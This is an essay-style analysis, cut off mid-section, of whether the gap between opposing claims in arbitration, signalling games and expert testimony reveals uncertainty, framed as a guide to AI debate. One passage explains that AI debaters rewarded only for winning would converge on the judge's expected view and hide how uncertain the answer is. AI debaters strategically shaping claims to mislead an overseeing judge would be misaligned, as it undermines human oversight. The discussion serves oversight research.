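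The midpoint is now a very good guide to the answer, since it reveals everything the parties know, but the gap is not, because of how the arbitrator chooses between the offers. The arbitrator's estimate is a weighted average of the midpoint and a private finding, which Gibbons calls a tie-breaker, so the estimate always lies on the same side of the midpoint as the finding. The arbitrator therefore chooses the higher offer whenever the finding is above the midpoint, even if the finding gets only 1% of the weight.

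To decide how bold to be, the parties must therefore forecast the arbitrator's private finding. The precision of their forecast is *H*′, and the gap follows from the earlier formula for a normal distribution:

- *H*′ = *h*ₐ(*h*₀ + *h*ₚ) / (*h*₀ + *h*ₚ + *h*ₐ)
- gap = √(2π / *H*′)

A little algebra makes the ingredients of the gap easier to see:

gap² = 2π × [1 / (*h*₀ + *h*ₚ) + 1 / *h*ₐ]

The first term in the brackets is the parties' own uncertainty about the fair wage. The second is the error in the arbitrator's investigation. Better information for the parties can shrink only the first term.

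Take a case where the public facts and the arbitrator's investigation each have a precision of 1, and let the parties' information improve:

| Precision of the parties' information (*h*ₚ) | Standard deviation of the arbitrator's final estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 3.07 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 2.62 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2.52 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.51 |

When the parties' information becomes a hundred times as precise, the standard deviation of the final estimate falls by 83%, but the gap between their offers narrows by only 18%. The offers stay about 2.5 apart even if the parties know the fair wage exactly and the arbitrator learns it from them.

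The resulting awards can differ noticeably from what the arbitrator considers fair. Suppose *h*ₚ is 100 and the parties' best estimate of the fair rise is 10%. They offer 8.74% and 11.26%. The arbitrator's own investigation suggests 10.6%, but after taking the midpoint into account, the arbitrator estimates the fair rise at 10.006%, give or take about a tenth of a point. The arbitrator must choose one of the offers and picks 11.26%. The gap of 2.5 points between the offers is far larger than the uncertainty about the fair rise.

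### When the gap does track the answer

The formula for gap² also implies that the gap would be a good measure of the parties' uncertainty about the answer if the arbitrator's investigation were perfect. The investigation's error would then be zero, and the gap would be 2.51 times the standard deviation of the parties' estimate. But such an arbitrator would already know the answer. Debate is meant for judges who know much less than the debaters, and the judge's error then accounts for most of the gap.

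The gap tracks answer uncertainty closely when the parties' information and the arbitrator's investigation improve together. If both precisions rise from 1 to 100, the standard deviation of the arbitrator's final estimate falls from 0.58 to 0.07 and the gap falls almost in proportion, from 3.07 to 0.35.

Kong, Silveira and Tang (2025), in *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*, use a model of this sort. They let the quality of the evidence vary between cases but assume it is the same for the parties and the arbitrator. They tested this assumption on wage disputes in New Jersey and found no significant difference. They prove that the gap always narrows as the evidence improves, and they use the gap in each case to estimate how good the evidence was. An outside researcher can therefore learn about uncertainty from the gap, provided that whatever makes a question hard for the parties also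 makes it hard for the judge. This condition would fail in a dispute that depends on records only the parties have seen, because their certainty wouldn't make the judge's own finding any more predictable.

The arbitrator in Gibbons's model learns nothing from the gap, however. Everyone knows how precise each source of information is, so the arbitrator could calculate the gap before either offer arrived. Whether the parties think the fair rise is 4% or 14%, the distance between their offers is the same. If the offers were unexpectedly far apart, the arbitrator would still use only the midpoint. A judge could learn something new from the gap only if the quality of the parties' evidence varied in ways the judge couldn't otherwise observe, and Gibbons's model doesn't include such variation.

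### Cautious parties

So far the union and the employer have cared only about the average award. Many people would accept a slightly worse average award to avoid a gamble. This risk aversion affects the gap because a bolder offer is a bigger gamble.

Armstrong (2004), in *A Comparison of Arbitration Procedures for Risk Averse Disputants*, calculated the effect of caution in a dispute where the ideal award has a standard deviation of $100. Two parties who cared only about the average award would make offers $251 apart. Parties cautious enough to pay $19 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $63 would make offers only $126 apart. Caution halved the gap, although the arbitrator was equally unpredictable in both cases. In the earlier example, making the parties' information a hundred times as precise narrowed the gap by less than a fifth. A judge who doesn't know how cautious the parties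 are could easily take a narrow gap as a sign that they are well informed.

Caution also makes the gap less sensitive to uncertainty. If the standard deviation in Armstrong's example doubled to $200, the gap between offers from parties who cared only about the average outcome would double too. The gap between the cautious parties' offers would grow by only about 43%, to $179, because the prospect of losing by a wide margin would hold them back.

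The more cautious side makes the more moderate offer, and Farber showed that the arbitrator is more likely to choose that offer. Researchers have reached different conclusions about how the other side responds. Wittman (1986), in *Final-Offer Arbitration*, found that both offers move away from the more cautious side, so a cautious union faces a bolder employer. Armstrong's numerical example has the same pattern. In simulations by Kong and colleagues, however, an employer facing a cautious union softened its offer a little.

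The difference seems to come from what the arbitrator learns. In the model of Kong and colleagues, the arbitrator infers the parties' estimate of the fair wage from their offers, so the ideal award usually ends up close to that estimate. If the employer's offer is much further from the estimate than the union's, the arbitrator will usually reject it, so the employer has reason not to be much bolder than a cautious union. When the arbitrator doesn't learn from the offers, the ideal award varies more and a bold offer is more likely to be chosen.

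Unequal caution also biases the midpoint as an estimate of the fair wage. The two pushes no longer cancel, so the midpoint shifts towards the bolder side. The arbitrator in Kong and colleagues' model can correct for this only by knowing how cautious the union is.

### What else has to hold

The results above also require the parties to have the same information and beliefs. Gibbons thought it more likely that each side of a real dispute would know some things the other didn't. There is also evidence that the two sides expect different things from the arbitrator. Bazerman and Farber cite a bargaining experiment in which people put the chance that the arbitrator would choose their own final offer at 68% on average, although the true average has to be 50%.

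Powers cites work by Dickinson showing that such optimism drives final offers apart. In the earlier wage case, suppose each side expects the arbitrator to lean about 0.9 points its way and knows that the other side disagrees. Each then gives itself a 68% chance of winning, and their best offers are 7.6 points apart instead of 5.0. The extra distance comes from optimism, since neither side is less sure about the arbitrator than before, but it could be mistaken for greater uncertainty.

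Samuelson (1991), in *Final-Offer Arbitration Under Incomplete Information*, analysed parties who each have private information about the case, and found that awards reflect its merits only crudely. Kong and colleagues point out that in Samuelson's model the side with the more extreme offer is also more likely to win, presumably because stronger evidence leads a side to make a bolder offer. The gap between the offers would then reflect honest disagreement as well as exaggeration.

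The parties must also have directly opposed interests in the size of the award. The union in Gibbons's model wants a higher wage whatever the fair wage is. A union that cared about fairness, or about its reputation with arbitrators, might make an offer closer to the employer's even if nobody had become more certain.

A debater that gains only from winning has even less reason to make an extreme claim. Suppose two AI models debate a numerical question and the judge picks the claim closer to the judge's own view. A debater that moves its claim towards its opponent's raises its chance of winning, and it loses nothing because the size of the number doesn't affect its reward. If both debaters can choose any number, both will choose the median of what they expect the judge to think. The gap will be zero however uncertain they are about the judge or the answer. In final-offer arbitration, the offers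 stay apart because a union that wins with a higher offer gets a higher wage.

Finally, everyone must know the rule that turns offers into an award. Armstrong varied this rule by letting the arbitrator award a weighted average of the two offers, with a weight of *x* on the offer closer to the arbitrator's ideal and 1 − *x* on the other. For parties who care only about the average award:

gap = 1 / [(2*x* − 1) × *f*(*m*)]

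In final-offer arbitration, *x* is 1. In the wage dispute, where the standard deviation is 2 points, this makes the gap 5 points. If the closer offer gets three quarters of the weight, the gap doubles to 10 points. If *x* is 2, the award goes past the closer offer by the whole distance between the two offers, and the gap shrinks to 1.7 points.

Brams and Merrill (1986), in *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration*, found a rule that can remove the gap. The arbitrator picks one of the offers if the arbitrator's ideal award lies between them, or if the offers meet or cross, and otherwise imposes the ideal award. A party can then make a moderate offer without giving up the chance of an extreme award in its favour. If the parties' expectations about the ideal award follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak, both offer the median, whether the standard deviation is 2 points or 20. A gap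 of zero under this rule can therefore reflect the same uncertainty as a gap of 5 points under ordinary final-offer arbitration.

At the other extreme, an arbitrator who always splits the difference puts equal weight on both offers. The formula then has no finite answer, because each side can always improve its result with a more extreme offer. Armstrong proved that this holds even for very cautious parties. Because nothing restrains exaggeration, the gap is unrelated to any kind of uncertainty.

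## What happens to the gap when exaggeration is free, costly or checkable?

A judge who always picks the midpoint between the debaters' claims encourages them to exaggerate without limit, but few judges do this. Most discount claims that look inflated, and debaters know it. How much the judge can learn from the gap then depends largely on what a debater loses by making an inflated claim.

### When claims cost nothing

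Offers in conventional arbitration are cheap talk, meaning they carry no direct penalty for the speaker and matter only through what the arbitrator believes. Gibbons models them with the same union, employer and private investigation as in his final-offer model, but the arbitrator awards whatever seems fair after hearing both offers.

In one equilibrium the offers contain no information, so the gap between them is noise. If the arbitrator ignores the offers, the parties may as well pick numbers at random, and if they do, the arbitrator is right to ignore them. Gibbons doubts that this describes real arbitration, because awards vary with the offers.

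A union alone could never tell the arbitrator anything. It wants a higher wage whatever the fair wage is, so if a higher claim ever produced a higher award, it would always make that claim. The same is true of an employer, which always wants a lower wage. But together they can reveal everything they know, because the arbitrator can compare their claims with each other and with the private investigation.

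In the simplest scheme, each side states what it knows. If the statements match, the arbitrator believes them. If they differ, the arbitrator compares both with the findings of an investigation and makes the side with the less reasonable claim pay the other a large sum. The investigation can be very rough. As long as its findings are correlated with what the parties know, a liar is more likely to pay than an honest party, so a large enough penalty makes lying unprofitable on average.

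A real arbitrator can't promise such a penalty, and has to make whatever award seems fair at the time. Gibbons relies instead on what the arbitrator believes after a mismatch. In an earlier example, the parties' best estimate of the fair rise was 10%, and they offered 8.74% and 11.26%. The same offers are an equilibrium in conventional arbitration. The arbitrator expects each side to exaggerate by 1.26 points, corrects for this, and infers an estimate of 10% from both offers. The arbitrator then combines that estimate with the findings of the private investigation and awards the result, instead of choosing one of the offers.

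If the union instead asks for 12.26%, its offer implies 11%, while the employer's still implies 10%. In Gibbons's equilibrium, the arbitrator then treats one of the offers as the parties' honest estimate, choosing the union's if the investigation came out above the midpoint of 10.5% and the employer's otherwise. This gives the union a 31% chance of getting about 12.25% and a 69% chance of getting about 8.75%. Its average award falls from 10% to 9.83%, so it does better by asking for 11.26%.

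These beliefs are hard to accept. An arbitrator who hears 12.26% instead of 11.26% would more naturally conclude that the union had exaggerated by an extra point. The equilibrium also depends on an exact match, so an honest difference of a tenth of a point would trigger the same response as a bluff. Gibbons acknowledges this sensitivity but thinks the rule resembles a reasonable procedure, in which an arbitrator might let both sides present and challenge each other's cases, ask whether they can now agree, and penalize the less reasonable side if they can't. Kong and colleagues see no reason to believe that arbitrators impose such penalties in practice.

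Even when the offers reveal everything, the gap need not mean anything in particular. Suppose the public facts point to a rise of 10%, the parties' private information to 12% and the arbitrator's investigation to 11%, all with the same precision of 1. The fair award is their average, 11%. Gibbons's equilibria include both of these:

| What the midpoint stands for | Employer's offer | Union's offer | Gap | Award |
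|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parties' best estimate, public facts included | 9.47% | 12.53% | 3.07 | 11% |
| The parties' private information alone | 8.93% | 15.07% | 6.14 | 11% |

The arbitrator learns the same thing from both pairs of offers, although one gap is twice the other. Gibbons proves that a continuum of such equilibria exists, with gaps of almost any size, and describes their differences as differences of language. If unions always added another five points to their claims, an arbitrator who knew this would subtract them and make the same award.

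A judge therefore needs to know the local convention to interpret the gap. Even then, the judge learns nothing from a gap of the expected size. An unexpected gap shows that somebody has departed from the convention, but not that the fair wage is uncertain.

### When lies have a price

Many exaggerations are costly, because an expert who stretches the evidence may lose credibility and a convincing distortion takes work. In *Competition in Signaling*, Vaccari (2021) studies two informed senders with opposed interests who can misreport at a cost.

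A decision maker has to accept or reject a proposal. Two senders, a supporter and an opponent, know its exact value, but she doesn't. She should accept if the value is positive and reject if it is negative. The supporter wants her to accept some bad proposals too, and the opponent wants her to reject some good ones. Each sender reports a value. A sender loses nothing by reporting honestly, but loses more the further a false report is from the truth, whether or not it changes her decision.

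Complete honesty can't be an equilibrium, because if the decision maker expected it, the supporter could pass off a slightly bad proposal as a slightly good one with almost no penalty. The reports can't be pure noise either. If she ignored them, nobody would accept the penalty for lying, so the reports would be true and she would be wrong to ignore them.

Vaccari finds equilibria in which the decision maker always chooses correctly, but they require her to hold strange beliefs. In one of them, the supporter reports the same high value for every moderately good proposal and the opponent tells the truth. If both senders instead report the same modest positive value, she has to conclude that the proposal is probably bad. Vaccari rules out such equilibria by assuming, roughly, that higher reports make the proposal look better and that the decision maker doesn't attribute a report to a sender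 who could only have lost by making it. These assumptions leave only one pattern of behaviour.

In that pattern, both senders tell the truth about very good and very bad proposals, because any lie big enough to change the decision would cost more than it was worth. Closer to the dividing line, each sender randomizes between telling the truth and exaggerating in its own direction. If the two senders are mirror images, the decision maker follows whichever report is more extreme, because that report would have cost too much to make if the truth had been very different. In final-offer arbitration, by contrast, a bolder offer is less likely to win.

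Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, use a convenient numerical example. If the proposal is worth *v* to the decision maker, acceptance is worth *v* + 1 to the supporter and *v* − 1 to the opponent, and a lie costs the square of its size. Both senders are then honest whenever *v* is more than 0.39 from zero. Vaccari's formulas give the following results for good proposals, and bad ones are the mirror image:

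| True value | Chance that both are honest | Average gap | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.33 | Neither choice is wrong |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.79 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 0.37 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 49% | 0.09 | 4% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 0 | 0% |

In this example, a wide gap is a good sign that the decision is close, but it doesn't indicate answer uncertainty, because both senders know the value exactly, as would anyone else who had seen the evidence. A decision maker who sees a wide gap can infer that the proposal's value is probably small, whether positive or negative, so a mistake would do little harm.

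The gap also depends on the penalty for lying. If the penalty is four times as large for both senders, the average gap for an evenly balanced proposal falls from 1.33 to 0.67, even though the evidence is the same. Each sender randomizes its claims so that the other can't gain by changing strategy, so how boldly a sender lies depends directly on its opponent's penalty and only indirectly on its own. A judge therefore can't interpret a bold claim just by knowing the penalty its sender faces for lying.

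Whether the reports fall on opposite sides of the line between good and bad proposals matters more than the size of the gap. Suppose the supporter reports 0.6 and the opponent 0.2. The opponent admits that a proposal is good only when it is, and then reports its exact value, so the decision maker knows that the value is 0.2. If the reports are 0.2 and −0.2, the gap is again 0.4, but the true value could be anywhere between the two reports, and she has no reason to prefer either choice.

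Even among conflicting reports, a wider gap can mean less doubt. These are the values that remain possible in the same example when the two senders make equal and opposite claims:

| Supporter's and opponent's reports | Gap | Possible true values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| 0.39 and −0.39 | 0.78 | −0.39 to 0.39 |
| 0.8 and −0.8 | 1.6 | −0.13 to 0.13 |
| 1 and −1 | 2 | Exactly 0 |

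As the two claims move apart, the range of possible true values widens at first. Beyond a gap of 0.78, the cost of lying starts to rule out some values. A supporter would never report 1 if the proposal were bad, and an opponent would never report −1 if it were good. Sanesi and Vaccari prove that a decision maker who hears both reports can be certain that the value is zero.

### Whether the opponent helps

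Sanesi and Vaccari studied when a decision maker gains from hearing a second, opposed source. In their example, a supporter who is the only source can report 0.39 for every proposal worth between −0.39 and 0.39, and the decision maker accepts them all, including the bad ones. When an opponent also reports, the decision maker sometimes rejects a good proposal, which she never does with the supporter alone, but she accepts far fewer bad ones. Her expected loss from wrong decisions falls by about four fifths.

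Sanesi and Vaccari prove that the opponent helps the judge whenever the supporter and the opponent are mirror images, as they are here. If they aren't, the opponent still helps as long as its lies are costly enough. When those lies are very costly, the opponent is nearly always honest, and the supporter gives up lying because it would rarely work.

This conclusion depends on what the decision maker would have done with only one source. In the example, she could refuse every proposal unless the supporter reported at least 1. The supporter would be willing to exaggerate that much for any good proposal but not for a bad one, so she would always decide correctly without an opponent. Sanesi and Vaccari find that a sufficiently sceptical decision maker is always better off with one source than with two. Their case for competition compares it with the least informative outcome under a single source.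 They select that outcome through an assumption about how the decision maker interprets reports, which they apply to both settings. The assumption is reasonable but not compelling, and a naturally sceptical judge may need a second debater less than their main result suggests.

### When the judge can check

In some disputes a party can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. Economists have a well-known argument, called unravelling, that even a single self-interested party will then reveal what it knows.

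Suppose an employer's audited accounts show the fair rise to be 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% or 10%, all equally likely beforehand. The employer can show the accounts or withhold them. If the arbitrator responded to silence by awarding the average, 6%, an employer whose accounts supported 2% or 4% would show them. Silence would then imply 6%, 8% or 10%, with an average of 8%, so an employer whose accounts supported 6% would show them too. This continues until silence implies 10%, and the arbitrator always learns the truth. But it only works if the arbitrator knows that the accounts exist and is very suspicious of silence.

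The arbitrator doesn't need this suspicion when both sides have the same accounts. The employer will produce them if they support a lower award than the arbitrator would make after silence, and the union will produce them if they support a higher one. Milgrom and Roberts analysed this kind of competition in 1986. In the version Vaccari describes, at least one side always tells the truth, and the decision maker chooses as well as if she were fully informed.

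The two sides may still ask for different amounts, but the arbitrator can reject any claim that the accounts contradict. The widest gap the debaters can defend is then the range of answers consistent with the evidence. This is probably as close as a gap can come to measuring uncertainty directly. But it reflects only the evidence the arbitrator has seen, and all the evidence together may leave much less uncertainty.

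The argument weakens if a party may have no evidence to show. Suppose the employer has the accounts only half the time and there is no union in the case. An employer who shows nothing may now have nothing to show, so the arbitrator can't assume the worst, and the best response is to award about 6.9%. An employer whose accounts support 8% or 10% therefore hides them and pretends not to have them. A union that independently has the accounts half the time would expose half of these cases. In the other half, the arbitrator can't tell whether the employer is hiding the accounts or doesn't have them, and a wide gap between the claims could reflect either.

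Shin studied courts where the parties may be uninformed. As Vaccari recounts, Shin found in 1998 that when everyone is equally well informed on average, two partisans who can withhold evidence but not falsify it always inform a court better than a single neutral investigator does. Shin suspected that this result depended on the ban on lying, and Vaccari confirmed that if the partisans can lie at some finite cost, a good enough investigator can be more useful to the court than both of them.

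Checking also fails when there is too much to check, as in Kovařík and Carey's coin-flip debate, where neither debater had time to reveal every flip.

### The same disputes under two rules

New Jersey provides an unusually good test of how the penalty for exaggeration affects the gap. Until 1996, its default for wage disputes between local governments and their police officers and firefighters was final-offer arbitration. The state then switched to conventional arbitration, partly because people thought the old system favoured the unions. Kong and colleagues studied the offers and awards before and after the change.

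In 586 final-offer cases from 1978 to 1995, the union on average asked for 1.7 percentage points more than the employer offered. The standard deviation of the gap was 1.6 points, and the largest gap was 12 points. The two sides' offers had a correlation of 0.57, as one would expect if both sides shared an estimate of the fair wage and each shifted its offer in its own favor. Public facts such as inflation would also move both offers together, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the offers gave arbitrators any new information.

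In the earlier formula for final-offer arbitration, the gap is about 2.51 standard deviations, so a gap of 1.7 points implies a standard deviation of about 0.68 points. This rough estimate measures judge uncertainty, not uncertainty about the fair wage.

The unions won 63% of the cases, which suggests that they made moderate offers to avoid losing. Kong and colleagues estimate the unions' aversion to risk and assume the employers were indifferent to it. With their estimate, a gap of 1.7 points implies an uncertainty of about 0.88 points, so the simple formula misses more than a fifth of the uncertainty.

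The gap also varied so much between disputes, with a standard deviation almost as large as the average of 0.68 points, that the average may describe few of them well.

Uncertainty about the fair wage was probably smaller. Kong and colleagues estimate that in a typical case the parties' information about the fair wage had an error of about 0.4 points, and in their model the arbitrator's information was equally good. By that estimate, someone who combined all the evidence would have been unsure of the fair wage by about 0.28 points, and the parties would have been unsure of the arbitrator's own finding by twice as much, 0.56 points. However, the evidence for equal quality is loose, since the data allow the arbitrator's information to be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3 times as precise as the parties'.

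After the switch, the parties could exaggerate without the risk that the arbitrator would have to choose the other side's offer. The average gap in 119 conventional cases from 1996 to 2000 was 2.48 points, up from 1.7 earlier. Because the disputes had also changed, Kong and colleagues used their model to simulate the same 119 cases under final-offer arbitration. The simulated gap averaged 0.92 points, so the change of rule had made the gap about 2.7 times as wide.

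The simulation's result depends on its model, but a simpler comparison gives a similar answer. In the *Online Appendix for "Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution"*, Kong, Silveira and Tang compared 158 actual cases from 1993 to 2000. After allowing for inflation, the local tax base and other differences, they found that the gap was 1.83 points wider under conventional arbitration.

In Gibbons's model, offers 6 points apart can reveal as much as offers 3 points apart, so a wider gap doesn't prove that the offers contained less information. Kong and colleagues therefore measured the information separately. An arbitrator who learns more from the offers should rely on them more, so the offers should account for more of the variation in awards. In the conventional cases, a very flexible statistical formula based on the offers and the public facts explained 50% of that variation. The simulations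 matched most closely when the offers conveyed the parties' information with only 33% of its original precision.

The uncertainty range for this estimate is 1% to 41%. Even at 41%, final offers would be more than twice as informative as conventional offers, and at 1%, arbitrators would learn almost nothing from conventional offers. But final offers count as 100% because the model assumes that arbitrators can infer everything the parties know from them. If real arbitrators learned less, the difference between the two systems would be smaller.

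Conventional arbitration nevertheless produced better awards. Kong and colleagues define the ideal wage as the one that best serves the public interest under New Jersey law. Nobody can observe it, so they compared simulated awards with simulated ideals. The average award missed the ideal by 0.19 points under conventional arbitration and by 0.35 points under final-offer arbitration. Conventional arbitrators knew less but could choose an amount between the two offers. This freedom outweighed the lost information at every level of precision in the estimated range, including the level at which they learned almost nothing from the offers.

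## Why do opposing court experts stand so far apart?

The unions and employers in New Jersey chose their own figures. In many lawsuits the figures come from expert witnesses, whom courts expect to be impartial whoever pays them. Opposing experts still end up far apart, mainly because lawyers pick experts whose honest opinions suit them, experts drift towards the side that hires them, and some questions leave so much to judgment that careful people answer them differently. Each cause relates differently to how uncertain the answer is, and experiments and court records give a rough idea of how much each contributes.

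### Shopping for an opinion

Suppose every expert is completely honest. Their opinions follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and each side consults *n* experts of its own and calls the one whose opinion suits it best. The judge hears the highest of one set of *n* opinions and the lowest of the other. On average:

gap = 2 × *E*ₙ × *σ*

Here *E*ₙ is the average value of the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. The last column below shows the *σ* that a gap of $6 a share would imply.

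| Experts consulted by each side | Expected gap | *σ* implied by a gap of $6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13*σ* | $5.32 |
| 5 | 2.33*σ* | $2.58 |
| 10 | 3.08*σ* | $1.95 |
| 100 | 5.02*σ* | $1.20 |

Nobody in this example exaggerates, but the gap is still misleading. Two experts picked at random would differ by 1.13*σ* on average, so when each side searches through ten experts, the profession looks almost three times as divided as it is. The judge never hears from the experts each side consulted but didn't call, so the judge can't tell which row of the table applies.

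The judge can still learn about *σ* from the gap, because selection only multiplies *σ*. If *n* stayed the same from case to case, wider gaps would reliably go with more divided experts. Even a rough idea of *n* helps, since increasing the search from 10 experts to 100 widens the gap by only 63%. A judge who was sure that each side had consulted between 5 and 50 experts could estimate *σ* to within a factor of about two, ignoring chance variation in which experts were consulted.

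But *n* probably varies. Consulting one more expert is worth more when opinions are more scattered, which would make the gap grow slightly faster than *σ*. It is also worth more when more money is at stake, so a billion-dollar case should produce a wider gap than a small one, even if the two questions are equally uncertain.

Lawyers may be able to search widely without consulting each expert. *Expert Asymmetry*, by Granato, Callister and Pang, reports that experts in securities class actions divide almost entirely into those who work for plaintiffs and those who work for defendants. A lawyer who knows their reputations can pick a favourable expert and contact only that one. The defendants' experts also had more prestigious affiliations and charged at least 36% more per hour, so the two sides may not search equally well. If one side in effect chose from 100 experts and the other from 10, the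 midpoint would move by about half of *σ* towards the side with the wider choice.

### Two extremes or one average

A court could avoid this by appointing a neutral investigator to collect opinions and average them. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compared the two systems mathematically. In their model, an adversarial court bases its estimate on each party's most favourable piece of evidence, while an idealized investigator averages a sample. The investigator is neutral but less well informed than the parties. Kobayashi and Froeb found that neither system is always better.

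One reason is statistical and depends on how the opinions are distributed. This table compares the midpoint of the two chosen opinions with the average of all the opinions both sides collected. Both methods are right on average, and the errors are given as standard deviations.

| Distribution of opinions | Experts per side | Error of the midpoint | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 0.41*σ* | 0.22*σ* |
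| Normal | 100 | 0.30*σ* | 0.07*σ* |
| Spread evenly between two limits | 10 | 0.20*σ* | 0.22*σ* |
| Spread evenly between two limits | 100 | 0.02*σ* | 0.07*σ* |

Splitting the difference between opposing experts works best when something stops them from going beyond a definite range, as audited accounts might. The most extreme opinions then lie close to the limits, and the point halfway between them is an excellent estimate of the centre. If opinions instead follow a normal distribution, the most extreme ones are flukes, and a court that hears only those loses most of the information the parties found. Splitting the difference also requires both sides to search equally hard for experts, and neither it nor using every opinion corrects an error that all the experts share.

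### Fifteen minutes with a lawyer

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), tested whether experts change their opinions once they work for a side. The researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two tools for assessing sex offenders. In return, the experts agreed to score case files for pay. The files supposedly came from a large legal case about whether to keep offenders confined.

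Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 108 of the experts came back three weeks later. A lawyer talked to each of them about a case for 15 minutes, telling half that he was working for the prosecution and the other half that he was working for the defence. The case was made up, and all the experts scored the same three main files.

One of the tools was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which gives a score out of 40, with 30 or more usually counting as dangerous. On all three files, the experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence.

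Records of real trials can't show whether working for a side changes an expert's scores, because a lawyer may have hired a severe expert for being severe. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* makes the same point about field studies, which show that experts favour their own side but can't show why. In the experiment, the researchers decided who worked for whom, so lawyers couldn't choose experts by their scores. The average gap of three points must therefore come from the effect of working for a side, as it would if a coin flip had assigned the sides. Since every expert had a side, the experiment can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored higher than they otherwise would have, the defence's scored lower, or both.

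The largest difference Murrie and colleagues found on either tool was an effect size *d* of 0.85, meaning that the two groups' average scores were 0.85 standard deviations apart. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if sides made no difference. That is a large effect for a 15-minute conversation, but the defence expert would still give the higher score in more than a quarter of such pairs.

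The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a court might. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs.

Allegiance explains only part of the difference between 3% and 29%. The gaps averaged three points and 29% of them were above six, so if they were roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation was about 5.4 points. Without the three-point shift, about 13% of pairs would still have been more than six points apart in the same direction. Allegiance roughly doubled the number of very wide gaps, but these experts were also much less consistent than the usual figures suggest.

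Lawyers can exploit that inconsistency by shopping for experts. A standard deviation of 5.4 points between pairs implies about 3.8 points between individual experts scoring the same file. If each side could see two experts' scores and call the more helpful expert, selection alone would add about 4.3 points to the average gap. With ten experts a side, it would add almost 12. These figures are rough, but they suggest that even choosing between two experts can widen the gap more than allegiance, the bias the experiment was designed to find.

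Allegiance may also be stronger in real cases than in the experiment, because experts work with lawyers for months and hope the lawyers will hire them again. But cross-examination, which the experiment didn't include, might restrain it.

The experts don't seem to have been lying. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes how an expert can come to feel part of a team and unknowingly give more weight to evidence that favors it. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that playing an adversarial role distorts lawyers' and other participants' beliefs about a case as well as their arguments. When Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the experts in their study their scores, the experts tended to think that other people were the ones vulnerable to bias. Those in public jobs suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

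For a judge, a sincere bias still belongs with the pushes *a* and *b*, because it depends on who hired the expert and not on the offender. In Vaccari's model, a higher penalty for lying narrows the gap, but a penalty would do little to change the testimony of experts who believe what they are saying.

### Soft instruments and doubtful people

The other tool in the experiment, the Static-99R, leaves much less to the scorer's judgment. It mostly counts facts, such as an offender's age and previous convictions, according to fixed rules, whereas scorers using the PCL-R must judge whether someone is "glib" or "superficially charming". According to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), the difference between the sides on the Static-99R was statistically significant for only one of four offenders. But Pacific Standard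 reports that in 18% to 20% of pairs, the prosecution's expert still scored the offender more than two standard errors higher.

Real cases show a similar pattern. *Rater (dis)agreement on risk assessment measures in sexually violent predator proceedings* (Meeks, Turner, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2009) compared the scores that opposing evaluators had given the same person. It measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if evaluators always match and 0 if their scores have nothing to do with who is being assessed. The correlation was 0.64 for the Static-99, an earlier version of the Static-99R, 0.48 for a third tool, the MnSOST-R, and 0.42 for the PCL-R.

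Those correlations make the difference between the tools look larger than it is. They imply that opposing evaluators typically differed by about 0.85 standard deviations on the Static-99 and 1.08 on the PCL-R, measured against the spread of each tool's scores. The gap was therefore roughly a quarter wider on the PCL-R, the more subjective tool.

In the experiment, the same experts used both tools on the same files. The size of the bias depended on the tool, though the tool can't have changed how likely an offender was to commit another crime. This is good evidence that the gap between opposing experts reflects how much the tool leaves to their judgment more than uncertainty about the offender.

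The PCL-R and the Static-99R measure different things, and whether a man is superficially charming is harder to settle than how many convictions he has. The wider gap on the PCL-R could therefore be a fair sign of uncertainty about psychopathy. But the court mainly wants to know whether the man is dangerous, and a narrow gap can be just as misleading about that. Two evaluators can agree exactly on his Static-99R score and still have little idea whether he will reoffend, because the score only places him in a group in which some people reoffended and others didn't.

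Fixed scoring rules also leave experts free to interpret the score, so two experts can report very different risks from the same one. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* (Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 109 experts about how they report Static-99R scores. Those who usually worked for the defence preferred to compare the offender with a routine sample and to give the chance of a new offence within five years. Those who usually worked for the prosecution preferred a high-risk sample and a ten-year period.

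The defence's evaluators were also more likely to report confidence intervals and the tool's error rates. Doubt helps the defence in these cases, so an expert's stated uncertainty can be partisan too, and asking experts how sure they are may not solve the problem. The survey can't separate allegiance from selection, since defence lawyers may give more work to experts who already favour confidence intervals.

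One experiment varied the evidence instead of the instrument. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarizes a study of experts who assessed police interviews with a child. Despite the title, the researchers concluded that allegiance may be more likely when the evidence is *not* blatantly flawed. A plainly suggestive interview leaves little to argue about, whereas a merely imperfect one gives a defence expert room to be harsher than a prosecution expert. That would support the earlier suggestion that pushes grow with answer uncertainty, but this is one study, and the researchers stated their conclusion cautiously.

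### Inside the Dell gap

Company valuation leaves experts at least as much room to disagree. In the Dell case, the shareholders' expert, Bradford Cornell, valued the company at $28.61 a share, while the company's expert, Glenn Hubbard, valued it at $12.68, a difference of about $28 billion in total. The judge went through their assumptions one by one.

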